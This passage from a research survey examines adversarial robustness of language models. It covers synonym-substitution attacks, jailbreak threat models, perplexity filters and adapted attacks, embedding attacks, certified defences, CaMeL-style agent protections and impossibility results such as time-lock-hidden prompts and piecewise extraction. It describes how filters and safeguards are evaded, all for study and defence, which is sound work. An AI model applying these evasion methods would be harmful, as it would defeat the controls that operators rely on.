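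They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole passages, and rejected any swap that the grammar checker flagged. People now agreed, on average, that the swaps preserved the meaning. The original TextFooler fooled the classifier on 85% to 95% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and the stricter version on 5% to 15%. Most of the original's success therefore came from changes that the attack's own rules should have excluded.

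The loose thresholds also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, which suggested that its search method was better. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's did slightly better (12.0% against 10.6% under the strict rules), although it needed over a hundred times as many queries. This confusion is easier to avoid with images because readers can check whether two papers used the same *ε*.

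Using a thesaurus instead of embeddings doesn't solve the problem. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 swaps by an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word as used in the sentence, and 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense. For example, such an attack may replace "recommend" with "urge" in "I highly recommend it".

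Human ratings are too slow to use at every step of a search, so attack programs use a second program to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that this checker is usually a neural network too, and can be wrong. In one example, a classifier correctly judged that "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". An attack changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly reported a contradiction. But the checker scored the old and new sentences as similar enough, so by the usual rules this counts as a successful attack on the classifier.

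Morris tested how often checkers fail by attacking two of them directly, replacing at least three words in a text with their opposites. Attacks on the classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on the checkers, so most reported classifier errors may be real. But a reported success rate combines classifier errors with checker errors, and only human readers can separate them.

### Why jailbreaks have no original to preserve

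A jailbreak can be made to fit this scheme if the original *x* is a plain harmful request, which the model correctly refuses, and the attacker rewords it until the model complies. But the constraints then serve little purpose. Preserving the meaning mattered for classifiers because it kept the right answer the same, whereas instructions for a bomb are the wrong answer to any prompt. Grammar and an innocent appearance matter when a person will read the text, but often nobody reads what an attacker types into a chatbot.

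An attacker does not have to state the harmful request. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) replaced the harmful words in a request with vague ones and appended a string found by automated search. The model still began a harmful answer. An attacker can also split a request into several innocent questions and ask them one at a time.

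However, if any text that leads to harmful output counts as an attack, the definition includes uninformative cases. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker supplied, where the output gives the attacker nothing new. They conclude that there is no agreed standard for which prompts are valid attacks, and they count this among the reasons adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

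Robustness problems are harder to define for language models than for image classifiers because harm has no formal definition and there are no clear limits on what an attacker can do. Attackers may now alter the model itself. Allowing this would have been pointless in image research, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate. But an attacker who retrains a chatbot to stop refusing gets useful answers from it.

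Attacks on text are harder to find because text changes a whole token at a time, and a program can't directly calculate and increase how harmful an answer is. Attack programs therefore optimize for a substitute, such as getting the model to begin its answer by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues report that people were still finding worse failures than programs could. This also makes defense harder, because adversarial training works best when a program can find strong attacks automatically.

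Evaluation is less reliable because the judge is usually another language model. A defence could run the same judge and block every reply that the judge labels harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score, even if the judge missed half of the harmful replies.

Rando and colleagues see two good reasons to study attacks, and they want each paper to state which applies. One is to expose a real vulnerability, which can be valuable without a precise definition of harm if the danger is clear. The other is to advance scientific understanding, for which researchers should choose a formal, well-defined sub-problem, as image researchers did with the norm ball. They admit that a decade of work has not solved even that problem. They argue that if researchers cannot make progress on a narrow problem, where progress can be measured, they have little hope with a vague one.

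They also record four opposing views:

- *Researchers are finally working on the real problem.* Small changes to images were always a stand-in. Researchers could invent similar exercises for text, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly preferred to study attackers without artificial limits.
- *Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent.* A chatbot simply has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can appear in many forms, including answers to harmless-looking questions.
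- *Several layers of defence may make failures rare enough.* They accept that this protects users, but warn that complicated and secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them properly.
- *Newer models are already harder to attack.* They think this is generally true of average attacks, but see little improvement against the worst ones.

The last view has gained support since they wrote, because FAR.AI tried random combinations of known techniques and found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models on its 2026 leaderboard. But such combinations are closer to an average attack than to the worst one, so the result does not settle the disagreement.

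The case for studying sub-problems depends on whether progress on them carries over to attackers who ignore the sub-problems' limits. For images, robustness within the norm ball partly carried over. For jailbreaks, Rando and colleagues say no meaningful bound exists, and they do not name a sub-problem they think would work.

### Admitting only common word pairs

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose a bound that doesn't require an original text to compare against. It allows a prompt if its pairs of neighbouring tokens are common enough in ordinary text. Many automatic attacks append gibberish to a request, and most of the token pairs in that gibberish are rare in ordinary text.

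To find out which pairs are common, they counted pairs in one trillion tokens from Dolma, a public collection of text. Their selection includes web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. The estimated probability that token *w*ₙ follows token *w*ₙ₋₁ is

P(*w*ₙ | *w*ₙ₋₁) = C(*w*ₙ₋₁, *w*ₙ) / C(*w*ₙ₋₁),

where C is the number of times that the pair, or the single token, occurs in the collection. They add one to the count of every pair, so a pair that never occurs gets a very small probability instead of zero.

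Perplexity measures how surprising a piece of text is under these probabilities. A window of eight tokens contains seven neighbouring pairs, and its perplexity is

PPL = ( 1/P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × 1/P(*w*₃ | *w*₂) × … × 1/P(*w*₈ | *w*₇) )^(1/7).

This is the geometric mean of the seven values of 1/P. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary pair has a probability of one in a hundred and a very rare pair one in a billion. If all seven pairs are ordinary, the perplexity is 100. Each rare pair multiplies it by ten:

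| Rare pairs among the seven | Perplexity | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 1 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 2 | 10,000 | Yes |
| 3 | 100,000 | No |

The limit is 38,276, and every eight-token window in the prompt has to stay below it. Boreiko and colleagues chose this figure so that 99.9% of windows from ordinary text would pass, and about 99.9% of the prompts in a separate collection of everyday instructions also passed. To choose the window length, they tested the filter on 95 gibberish strings from an earlier attack, and it caught all of them with eight-token windows. Counting longer runs of tokens instead of pairs made the filter worse, because most long runs are rare even in good prose.

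The limit is very lenient. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so if every token were equally likely to follow every other, all text would have a perplexity of exactly 32,000, which is below the limit. A prompt can therefore pass even if its token pairs are, on average, slightly less likely than pairs chosen uniformly at random. The limit also admits an enormous number of prompts. Even if only 100 tokens could follow each token, there would be more than 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 50 tokens.

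The threat model also limits the attacker to a single message. The attacker may read the model's parameters, but cannot write the start of the model's answer or remove the safety instructions that the operator places before the conversation. Boreiko and colleagues record how much computation each attack uses.

The evaluation covered five attacks on ten models, using 300 harmful requests. GCG and PRS search for tokens to add to the request, and the added text usually looks like gibberish. AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR use language models to produce more fluent text. Each attack ran first in its original form and then in an adapted version that discards any change that would exceed the filter's limit. The figures are average success rates over the ten models.

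| Attack | Original, no filter | Original, with filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter lowers an informed attacker's success rate with PRS only from 89% to 82%, but an evaluator who tested only the original attacks would have concluded that it stops PRS completely. The table also shows that when all five attacks had to meet the same limit, the two that began as gibberish did best, even though researchers had valued fluent attacks for their ability to get past perplexity filters.

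The adapted strings still don't read like English. In one example, the perplexity of the added text fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just inside the limit, but the text was a jumble of familiar words. Boreiko and colleagues also tried a stricter limit that only 95% of ordinary text would pass. PRS then struggled to exceed a 25% success rate against the smallest Llama 2 model. But an operator using that limit would turn away many more ordinary users, and the 25% is only what one search achieved. When the researchers tried prompts from the stricter tests on larger models, including GPT-4o, success rates mostly stayed high.

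Earlier filters calculated perplexity with a neural language model instead. Boreiko and colleagues prefer counted pairs because the measure is the same whatever model is under attack, and because anyone can look up which pair made a prompt fail. In a comparison on 50 requests, adapted PRS succeeded 62% of the time against both kinds of filter, but needed more than four times as much computation against the neural one. They warn that an evaluator with limited computing power could mistake this higher computation requirement for greater robustness.

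### Which attacks does the filter exclude?

In practice, an operator can enforce a perplexity limit but not a norm ball, because a program can check the perplexity of every incoming prompt, whereas a classifier that receives an altered picture has no original to compare it with. An attacker can send gibberish unless the filter is running. When it is running, the attacker is confined to the admitted set, and the 82% figure applies to an attack that could be made on the whole system.

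The filter excludes unusual text, which is not the same as harmful text. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests into other languages and found that the filter rejected 0.3% of them in English, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. An evaluator who uses this limit therefore leaves many plain Finnish questions out of the test, but can still include a jumble of English words.

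Fluent jailbreaks easily pass the limit of 38,276. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) wrote harmful requests in the style of human persuasion and measured an average perplexity of 23.62. It used a different measure, so the number isn't directly comparable with the limit, but it indicates very ordinary prose. Role-play and invented scenarios are similar, since they get past the model's training through the story rather than an odd string of tokens.

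The ten models that Boreiko and colleagues attacked date from 2023 and 2024. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested newer ones, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, with 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. Four of the six models refused all 100 without added defences, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The team also ran a perplexity filter at five settings. It flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, although 346 of them contained a successful jailbreak.

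This filter differs from the one Boreiko and colleagues built, and Pratap and colleagues did not adapt their prompts to it, so their study does not update the 82% figure. It does show that people share working jailbreaks that a perplexity filter cannot recognise, and an attacker can use these without adapting them.

Pratap and colleagues also spread harmful requests over four messages. This worked on all six models, in 5% to 76% of conversations, even though a program monitored them for signs of harm. Boreiko and colleagues exclude such attacks by allowing only one message. Checking each message for rare pairs would probably not have helped, because every message was fluent.

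Like the norm ball, the perplexity limit defines exactly which inputs an attacker may use, so two teams can test the same set. But it doesn't provide a right answer as the norm ball does, so a judge still has to read the replies. On 2,000 replies, the judge used by Boreiko and colleagues agreed with human labels 92% of the time but missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks.

### Changing the numbers inside the model

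Another proposal applies the norm ball inside the model, to the embeddings. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, which in the smallest Llama 2 model is a list of 4,096 numbers. An attacker who has the model's parameters can change these numbers directly, much as an image attacker changes pixel values.

Schwinn and colleagues adjusted the embeddings at several positions in the prompt, with no limit on the size of the changes, until the model was likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. On a standard set of harmful requests, the smallest Llama 2 chat model did so every time, and the search was orders of magnitude faster than a search for text. That 100% success rate measures agreement at the start of the answer, which is easier to get than a useful harmful answer. In some of their examples, the model then repeated the same phrase over and over.

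A bounded version limits the size of the change to the original prompt's embeddings. *MixAT* (2025) describes it as a search for a perturbation *δ* inside a ball of radius *ε*, which is added to those embeddings. The set of allowed inputs is again exactly defined and the search is again smooth, but the set has little to do with anything people can type.

Llama 2's embedding space is continuous, but only 32,000 points in it correspond to tokens. A small ball around one token's embedding may contain no other token's embedding. In that case, the ball around a whole prompt contains infinitely many inputs, but the original prompt is the only one a person could type.

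The ball also excludes most real jailbreaks. It keeps the number of tokens fixed, which rules out adding a sentence. Rewriting the request as a story or translating it into French would usually change both the length and the tokens. Increasing *ε* until the ball contains every token would allow any text of the same length. A model that withstood every attack in that larger set would also withstand every prompt of that length, which would be a very strong result. But attacks in the larger set are almost as unrestricted as the unlimited attack that succeeded every time on Llama 2, and a model's failure against them does not show that anyone could cause the same failure by typing.

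Attackers who have downloaded a model's parameters can change embeddings, but as Schwinn and colleagues point out, nothing forces them to stay within *ε*. An attacker who types into a chat window can't reach the points between tokens. Neither attacker fits the bounded attack, just as Gilmer and colleagues found no real attacker who had to keep image changes invisible. The results also apply to only one model at a time, because different models have different embeddings.

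Embedding attacks have been more useful for training. Adversarial training needs many attacks, and searching for text attacks is slow. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), Xhonneux and colleagues showed in 2024 that training against embedding changes considerably improves resistance to typed attacks with a small fraction of the usual computation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on a mathematical model, in which an upper limit on the damage from typed jailbreaks falls as the radius used in training grows. MixAT nevertheless combines embedding changes with text attacks.

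These results are some reason to expect that training a model this way makes it more resistant to typed attacks. But they don't show how to convert a success rate measured inside the ball into one for typed prompts. To learn how well one rate predicts the other, an evaluator would have to run both kinds of attack on the same models, as Kang and colleagues did for images when they tested defences with fog and snow.

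## What can be guaranteed for every possible prompt?

A certificate requires an exact set of inputs and an exact definition of failure. Programs that rate film reviews as positive or negative can meet both conditions, because the attacker may change a given review only in listed ways and a failure is a wrong rating. Researchers can therefore adapt proofs they first developed for images.

### Certificates for small changes to a text

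Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let the attacker replace any or all of a review's words with similar ones. Each word has up to eight replacements, which must have similar embeddings and must not make the review much less probable according to a language model. The median review has 10³¹ permitted versions, so nobody can test them all. The proof uses a method called interval bound propagation:

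1. For each number in a word's embedding, find the smallest and largest values among the word and its replacements.
2. Go through the network one calculation at a time and find the smallest and largest result that each could give. For example, if *a* is between 1 and 2 and *b* is between 0 and 3, then 2*a* − *b* is between −1 and 4.
3. The last calculation gives a range for the review's score. If the whole range is on the positive side, no permitted combination of words can make the rating negative.

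Each range contains every value the attacker could produce, but it may also contain impossible values. Suppose two numbers depend on the same word and always rise together. Their difference may hardly change, but the method subtracts the smallest value of one from the largest value of the other, as if they were independent. The proof can therefore fail for a review on which the classifier is robust. The excess width grows with every layer of the network. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried the method on BERT, a deep language network from 2018, and the ranges were too wide to use.

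Jia and colleagues trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow. They could guarantee that the best one rated 74.2% of test reviews correctly in every permitted version. An attack program lowered its accuracy to 75.0%, so its true worst-case accuracy is between those two figures. The same attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design to 7.9%. This training reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long.

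The guarantee does not cover attacks that add or delete a word. It also depends on the replacement lists, since a replacement that changes the meaning may change the right answer. Jia and colleagues considered a simpler defence that treats similar words as identical, but chains of similar words would have put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

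Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved a guarantee for a system that screens prompts before they reach a chatbot. The system uses a filter that labels text harmful or safe. The filter may label a plain harmful request *P* correctly but mislabel it when an attacker adds gibberish to the end. Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, erasing up to *d* tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

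If the attacker added *d* tokens or fewer, one of the shortened versions is exactly *P*. So if the filter recognises *P* as harmful, the system rejects the attacked prompt, whatever tokens were added. The system therefore catches at least as large a share of these attacked requests as the filter catches of plain ones, which is easy to measure. As the filter, Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 plain harmful requests. A small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task caught all 120 requests in its test set.

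The same argument works when the attacker can add tokens in other places, but the system then has many more versions to check. These are the numbers for an incoming prompt of 50 tokens:

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 10¹⁴ |

Kumar and colleagues tested limits of up to six scattered tokens, and at six, checking a prompt already took 28 seconds with the small classifier. Each extra check can also wrongly reject a harmless prompt, but the Llama 2 version still accepted 97% of harmless prompts when checking for up to 20 tokens at the end.

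An attacker can escape the guarantee by adding more than *d* tokens. Rewriting the request as a story or translating it into another language also escapes it, because deleting tokens then cannot recover *P*. The filter might still recognise the rewritten request, but the proof does not guarantee this.

A version of randomized smoothing for text randomly changes characters in a prompt to try to disrupt any gibberish in it. The guarantee in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes that changing at least *k* characters of an added string disables the jailbreak with probability at least 1 − *ε*. An attack string that tolerates more changes could violate this assumption.

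### Capping the probability of each answer

All these certificates apply to an original text that an attacker has altered. A guarantee for every possible prompt can't rely on an original text, so it has to limit how the system responds. A program that refuses every request meets any such limit but is useless, so the difficulty is to set a limit that still allows good answers.

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit the chance that a chatbot with a narrow job, such as answering health questions, gives advice on something else, such as tax fraud, whatever anyone types. The system, VALID, uses two models. The main model *L* takes the prompt *x* and generates an answer *y*. The guide model *G*, trained only on the permitted subject, never receives the prompt. It supplies only *G*(*y*), the probability that it would have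 generated *y* itself.

If *y* has *N* tokens, the system accepts it only when

*L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*).

The operator chooses *k*, and the system accepts more answers when *k* is larger. If the system rejects an answer, the main model generates another. After *T* rejections, the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. On a single attempt, the system can return *y* only if the main model writes it, which has probability *L*(*y* | *x*), and the answer passes the test.
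2. If *y* passes, that probability is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). If *y* fails, the system never returns it. In both cases the chance of returning *y* on this attempt is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*).
3. There are at most *T* attempts. Adding up their chances gives the limit for the whole system *M*:

*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*).

The limit does not depend on the prompt, so it holds for any prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet. By contrast, the statistical guarantee in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) covers only prompts from the same distribution as its data, and does not cover attackers who adapt.

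For example, with *k* = 4, one attempt and answers of 20 tokens, 2^*k* is 16 and the limit is (16*p*)^20, where *p* is the guide's average (geometric mean) probability per token.

| Answer | Guide's average probability per token | Limit on the system's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.1 | 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000 (no restriction) |
| Tax-fraud advice | 0.001 | 0.016²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶ |

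Suppose a jailbreak makes the main model 90% likely to write this tax-fraud answer. That is far above 10⁻³⁶, so the system rejects the answer every time. An attacker would have to find a prompt that makes the main model extremely unlikely to write the answer for the system to accept it.

The limit applies to each exact answer separately, and advice on tax fraud has a vast number of possible wordings. The chance that the model gives any of them is at most the sum of their limits. Emde and colleagues cannot calculate this sum, because there are too many forbidden answers and nobody can describe the whole set precisely. The sum could also be too large to be useful. In the example, the limits for all forbidden 20-token answers add up to 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, times the total probability that the guide gives them, so the sum is below 1 only if that total is below about 10⁻²⁴.

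Emde and colleagues instead report the largest limit for any answer in a test collection of forbidden answers. This limit holds for every prompt, but only for answers in the collection. They suggest that an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year should aim for a limit of about 10⁻⁹. That calculation covers a single forbidden answer, and the limits for a thousand would add up to a thousand times as much.

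Tighter limits make the system less useful. Emde and colleagues tested a medical version, with Llama 3 as the main model, on a standard set of medical research questions. They counted a question as correct only if Llama 3 chose the right answer and the system accepted the written version of it.

| Limit for each forbidden answer in the collection | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
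| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The system can still give harmful answers on the permitted subject. The guide measures whether an answer resembles text about medicine, and "take twenty tablets" resembles it about as well as "take two tablets". Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a small guide may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Because the guide isn't given the prompt, the system may also accept an answer that fits a different question. In their example, a tax chatbot can correctly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, but that answer is bad advice on how often to shower.

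The method suits chatbots with a narrow subject. A general assistant is allowed to discuss almost everything, including chemistry and computer security, so a guide trained on all those subjects would give many harmful answers a reasonable probability.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email or run programs. Many attacks on agents try to make them take a particular action, and actions are easier to define exactly than harmful text. For example, a program can check whether an agent is about to email an address that the user did not supply.

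*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out a general principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), it treats the model as a black box and checks each use of a tool according to where the data came from. Suppose that a user asks an assistant to summarise today's emails and send the summary to a manager. A design like CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

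1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a plan as a short program: fetch the emails, summarise them, send the summary to the manager.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary.
3. The software that runs the plan labels every piece of data with its source. Anything made from an email carries the email's label.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software compares the labels with a set of rules. One rule might forbid taking a recipient's address from an email.

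An email might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Even if this instruction fools the second model, the plan has no step that sends passwords, and the second model cannot add one. This protection does not depend on the wording of the attack, so it holds for every possible email.

The email can still change the content of the summary. The attacker might get the assistant to tell the manager that a meeting is cancelled, and the plan would deliver this false message as intended. Damianakis and Psounis note that even the strongest guarantees of this kind cover only which steps an agent takes and where data can go. The model still confuses data with instructions.

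Computer scientists call the strictest version of this guarantee noninterference. If two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs *u* and *u′*, then

Pr[protected behaviour | *u*] = Pr[protected behaviour | *u′*].

The attacker's text then has no effect on the protected behaviour. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a theorem of this kind for a small programming language for agents. One version holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The theorem does not cover whether a program finishes, so an attacker might still be able to stall the agent.

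Useful agents often have to violate noninterference. For example, an assistant that answers email must let each email influence its reply. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. A proof of relative security shows that an attacker gains no new leak by fooling the model, but not that the reference agent is safe, since a badly designed plan can leak data without any injection.

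All these guarantees depend on correct rules and correct software around the model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python, because some of its features make it hard to prove where data can go. Agents that keep data between tasks are also harder to protect, because text from an email can influence a later plan if the agent saved it without the label. *SPA* (2026) keeps the labels on saved data and requires a complete plan before any tool runs, but its tests show that strong enforcement makes agents less useful.

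The designs do not prevent jailbreaks, because the person who types a jailbreak into a chatbot is the user whose instructions the system trusts, and the harm is in the text the model writes.

### Wolf and colleagues: rare behaviour and long prompts

Some researchers have tried to prove that language models cannot be made safe against every prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

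*P* = *α* *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊.

The weight *α* is the share of the bad part before anyone types a prompt, and safety training can make it tiny. The attacker writes sentences that are typical of the bad part. Each sentence is evidence that the text comes from *P*₋, and by Bayes' rule it raises the odds of the bad part. If the logarithm of the odds rises by at least *β* per sentence on average, the bad part takes over after roughly log(1/*α*)/*β* sentences. The exact theorem gives a length of

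(1/*β*) × (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

sentences, where *ε* is how close the whole model must come to behaving as badly as *P*₋. With *α* at one in a billion, *β* = 5 and *ε* = 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. Safety training that made the bad part another billion times rarer would add only about four more.

Wolf and colleagues tested this on a Llama 2 chat model. They trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as the prompt for the original. From their estimates of *α* and *β*, they predicted that about three sentences would be enough, which was close to what they observed. They also proved that a fixed safety instruction at the start of the conversation only lengthens the required prompt. Generating *n* answers and keeping the best-behaved one also only lengthens it, by log(*n*)/*β* sentences.

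The theorem has stricter conditions than the paper's summary, which refers to any behaviour with a non-zero probability. The model must contain a bad part that keeps behaving badly after every prompt, and each new sentence must keep separating that part from the good part. A model could give some harmful answer a tiny probability without containing such a part. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can write a long enough prompt and that only the prompt steers the model.

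Controls outside the model are therefore unaffected. VALID's limit does not depend on the prompt, so a longer prompt cannot raise it, and designs like CaMeL assume the attacker can fool the model. Erase-and-check still catches the additions it covers, because its proof is about the filter rather than the model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory.

### Glukhov and colleagues: filtering by meaning

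A filter can block a harmful answer after the model has written it, so it seems to avoid this problem. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give three arguments against relying on filters that judge meaning.

Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly determine for every program whether it is malicious. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge.

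Their second argument also works for texts of limited length. Suppose the model can apply any reversible code that the user describes. For any forbidden text *f* and permitted text *s*, some code turns *f* into *s*. A user who knows the code can receive *s* and recover *f*, so a filter that judges by meaning would have to forbid *s* too. A filter that sees only the answer and does not know which code the user has must therefore forbid everything or permit everything. The result does not apply to a filter that also reads the prompt, where the user describes the code. It also assumes the model applies the code correctly, which was harder for the models of 2023 than for models that can run programs.

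The third argument applies to filters of any kind. An attacker can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them. Each part of a malicious program may be ordinary code, so a filter that checks one part at a time has no basis for blocking them. Even if the filter permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", a user can ask about a forbidden text one bit at a time and recover 1,000 characters with about 8,000 questions, provided the model follows the instructions.

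A collection of harmless answers helps an attacker only if the attacker knows which pieces to ask for and how to combine them, and doesn't already know everything the answers could add. But blocking individual dangerous answers may not stop an attacker from working out the same information. A follow-up paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), therefore proposes that evaluators measure how much a model's answers help an adversary infer forbidden knowledge. It warns that real protection against this will make models less useful to harmless users.

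An operator can still guarantee safety by approving every permitted prompt and answer in advance, along with their combinations. The chatbot then works like a large lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend access control, which restricts what untrusted inputs and outputs can reach. The agent designs use this approach, and proving that an email cannot add a step to a plan does not require a filter that understands the email. VALID's limit on each answer also still holds, but it does not restrict what a user can learn by combining several permitted answers.

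### Ball and colleagues: the cost of filtering

A filter that checks both prompts and answers may still lack the computing power to interpret them. Operators usually want a filter that uses much less compute than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that some models can interpret harmful prompts that no such filter can detect.

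The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve with enough computation but nobody can solve quickly. The puzzle is to calculate

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers *p* and *q*, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Someone who does not know *p* and *q* has to square *r* a total of *t* times, one after another. Someone who knows them can first replace the exponent 2^*t* by its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). In a toy case with *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the exponent shrinks from 1,024 to 24, and both routes give 16. With large numbers the saving is enormous.

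The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle, whose solution is easy to calculate with *p* and *q*, and uses the solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes random choices between words, and the attacker uses these bits to make the choices.
3. The model works out the bits from the words of the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
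4. A filter that is much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it cannot tell this prompt from an ordinary one.

Ball and colleagues constructed the model for the proof, so the theorem shows that such models exist, not that any current chatbot is one. They accept that the model's behaviour is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as a flaw in Ethereum contracts that cost over 60 million dollars in 2016. The result extends to much more powerful filters if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key that the attacker can use. In either case, the operator has to worry about a model that actively helps attackers.

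They prove a similar result for filters that read the answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. For this proof they construct both the model and the definition of harm, under which an answer is harmful if it hides a puzzle with a harmful solution. A more realistic example of harm that is hard to spot is a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain customers.

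The results depend on unproved assumptions. The puzzle is secure only if nobody can find a shortcut without knowing *p* and *q*. A fast way to factor *n* would provide such a shortcut. Factoring particular numbers of a given size would not refute the assumption, because an attacker can choose a larger *n*.

A large quantum computer would break this puzzle. Researchers have since built time-lock puzzles from a different problem, learning with errors, which cryptographers think may resist quantum computers. The versions with keys need only public-key encryption or one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

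Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem about prompts does not apply to a filter that has as much computing power as the model or can inspect the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside the model, because an operator with a filter that powerful could use it in place of the model. Another option for agents is to restrict what they can do. An agent that has no way to send passwords cannot carry out a hidden request to send them, even if the filter misses the request and the model tries to follow it.

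## Can a list of attack types show how much has been tested?

The guarantees that hold for every prompt restrict only particular answers or actions, so evaluators still have to test for everything else. Since they cannot try every prompt, some researchers propose sorting attacks into a finite list of types and counting how many of them a test covers.

Damianakis and Psounis explain why a list of attack types might show how much prompt injection testing has covered. They conjecture that successful injections use a fairly small number of strategies, such as pretending to be the user or writing the instruction in a cipher, and that rewording an attack usually produces another with the same strategy. If so, a tester who rewords one attack a thousand times may learn less than one who tries a few attacks of every type.

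A list of attack types can represent the full range of prompts only if the list is complete and its types are uniform. A complete list has a type for every important attack. If a type is uniform, then when one attack of that type fails against a model, others of the same type will usually fail too.

### An audit of 932 papers

*Talk is (Not) Cheap*, an audit by Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built its list from 932 papers published between 2023 and 2026. The team used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract every attack that works on a deployed model without retraining it. Gemini found 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers. Many were the same attack under different names, including 29 names for GCG, the search for gibberish strings. Merging the duplicates left 2,521 distinct attacks.

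Iyer and colleagues sorted these attacks into a list of 507 types. Only 401 types contain an attack from the papers. The researchers added the other 106, such as an injection hidden in a calendar invitation, based on the security literature and their own reasoning about what an attacker might do. These additions help testers prepare for attacks that none of the papers mentioned, but they also make the total partly a matter of choice, since another team might have added 50 or 300.

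Each type goes into one cell of a grid. The rows are the attacker's goals, and the columns are techniques, sorted by the kind of defence they get around. Each cell below shows the number of types in it, with letters for which of three major benchmarks test it: HarmBench (H), which tests whether models produce harmful content, and InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A), which test agents against injections.

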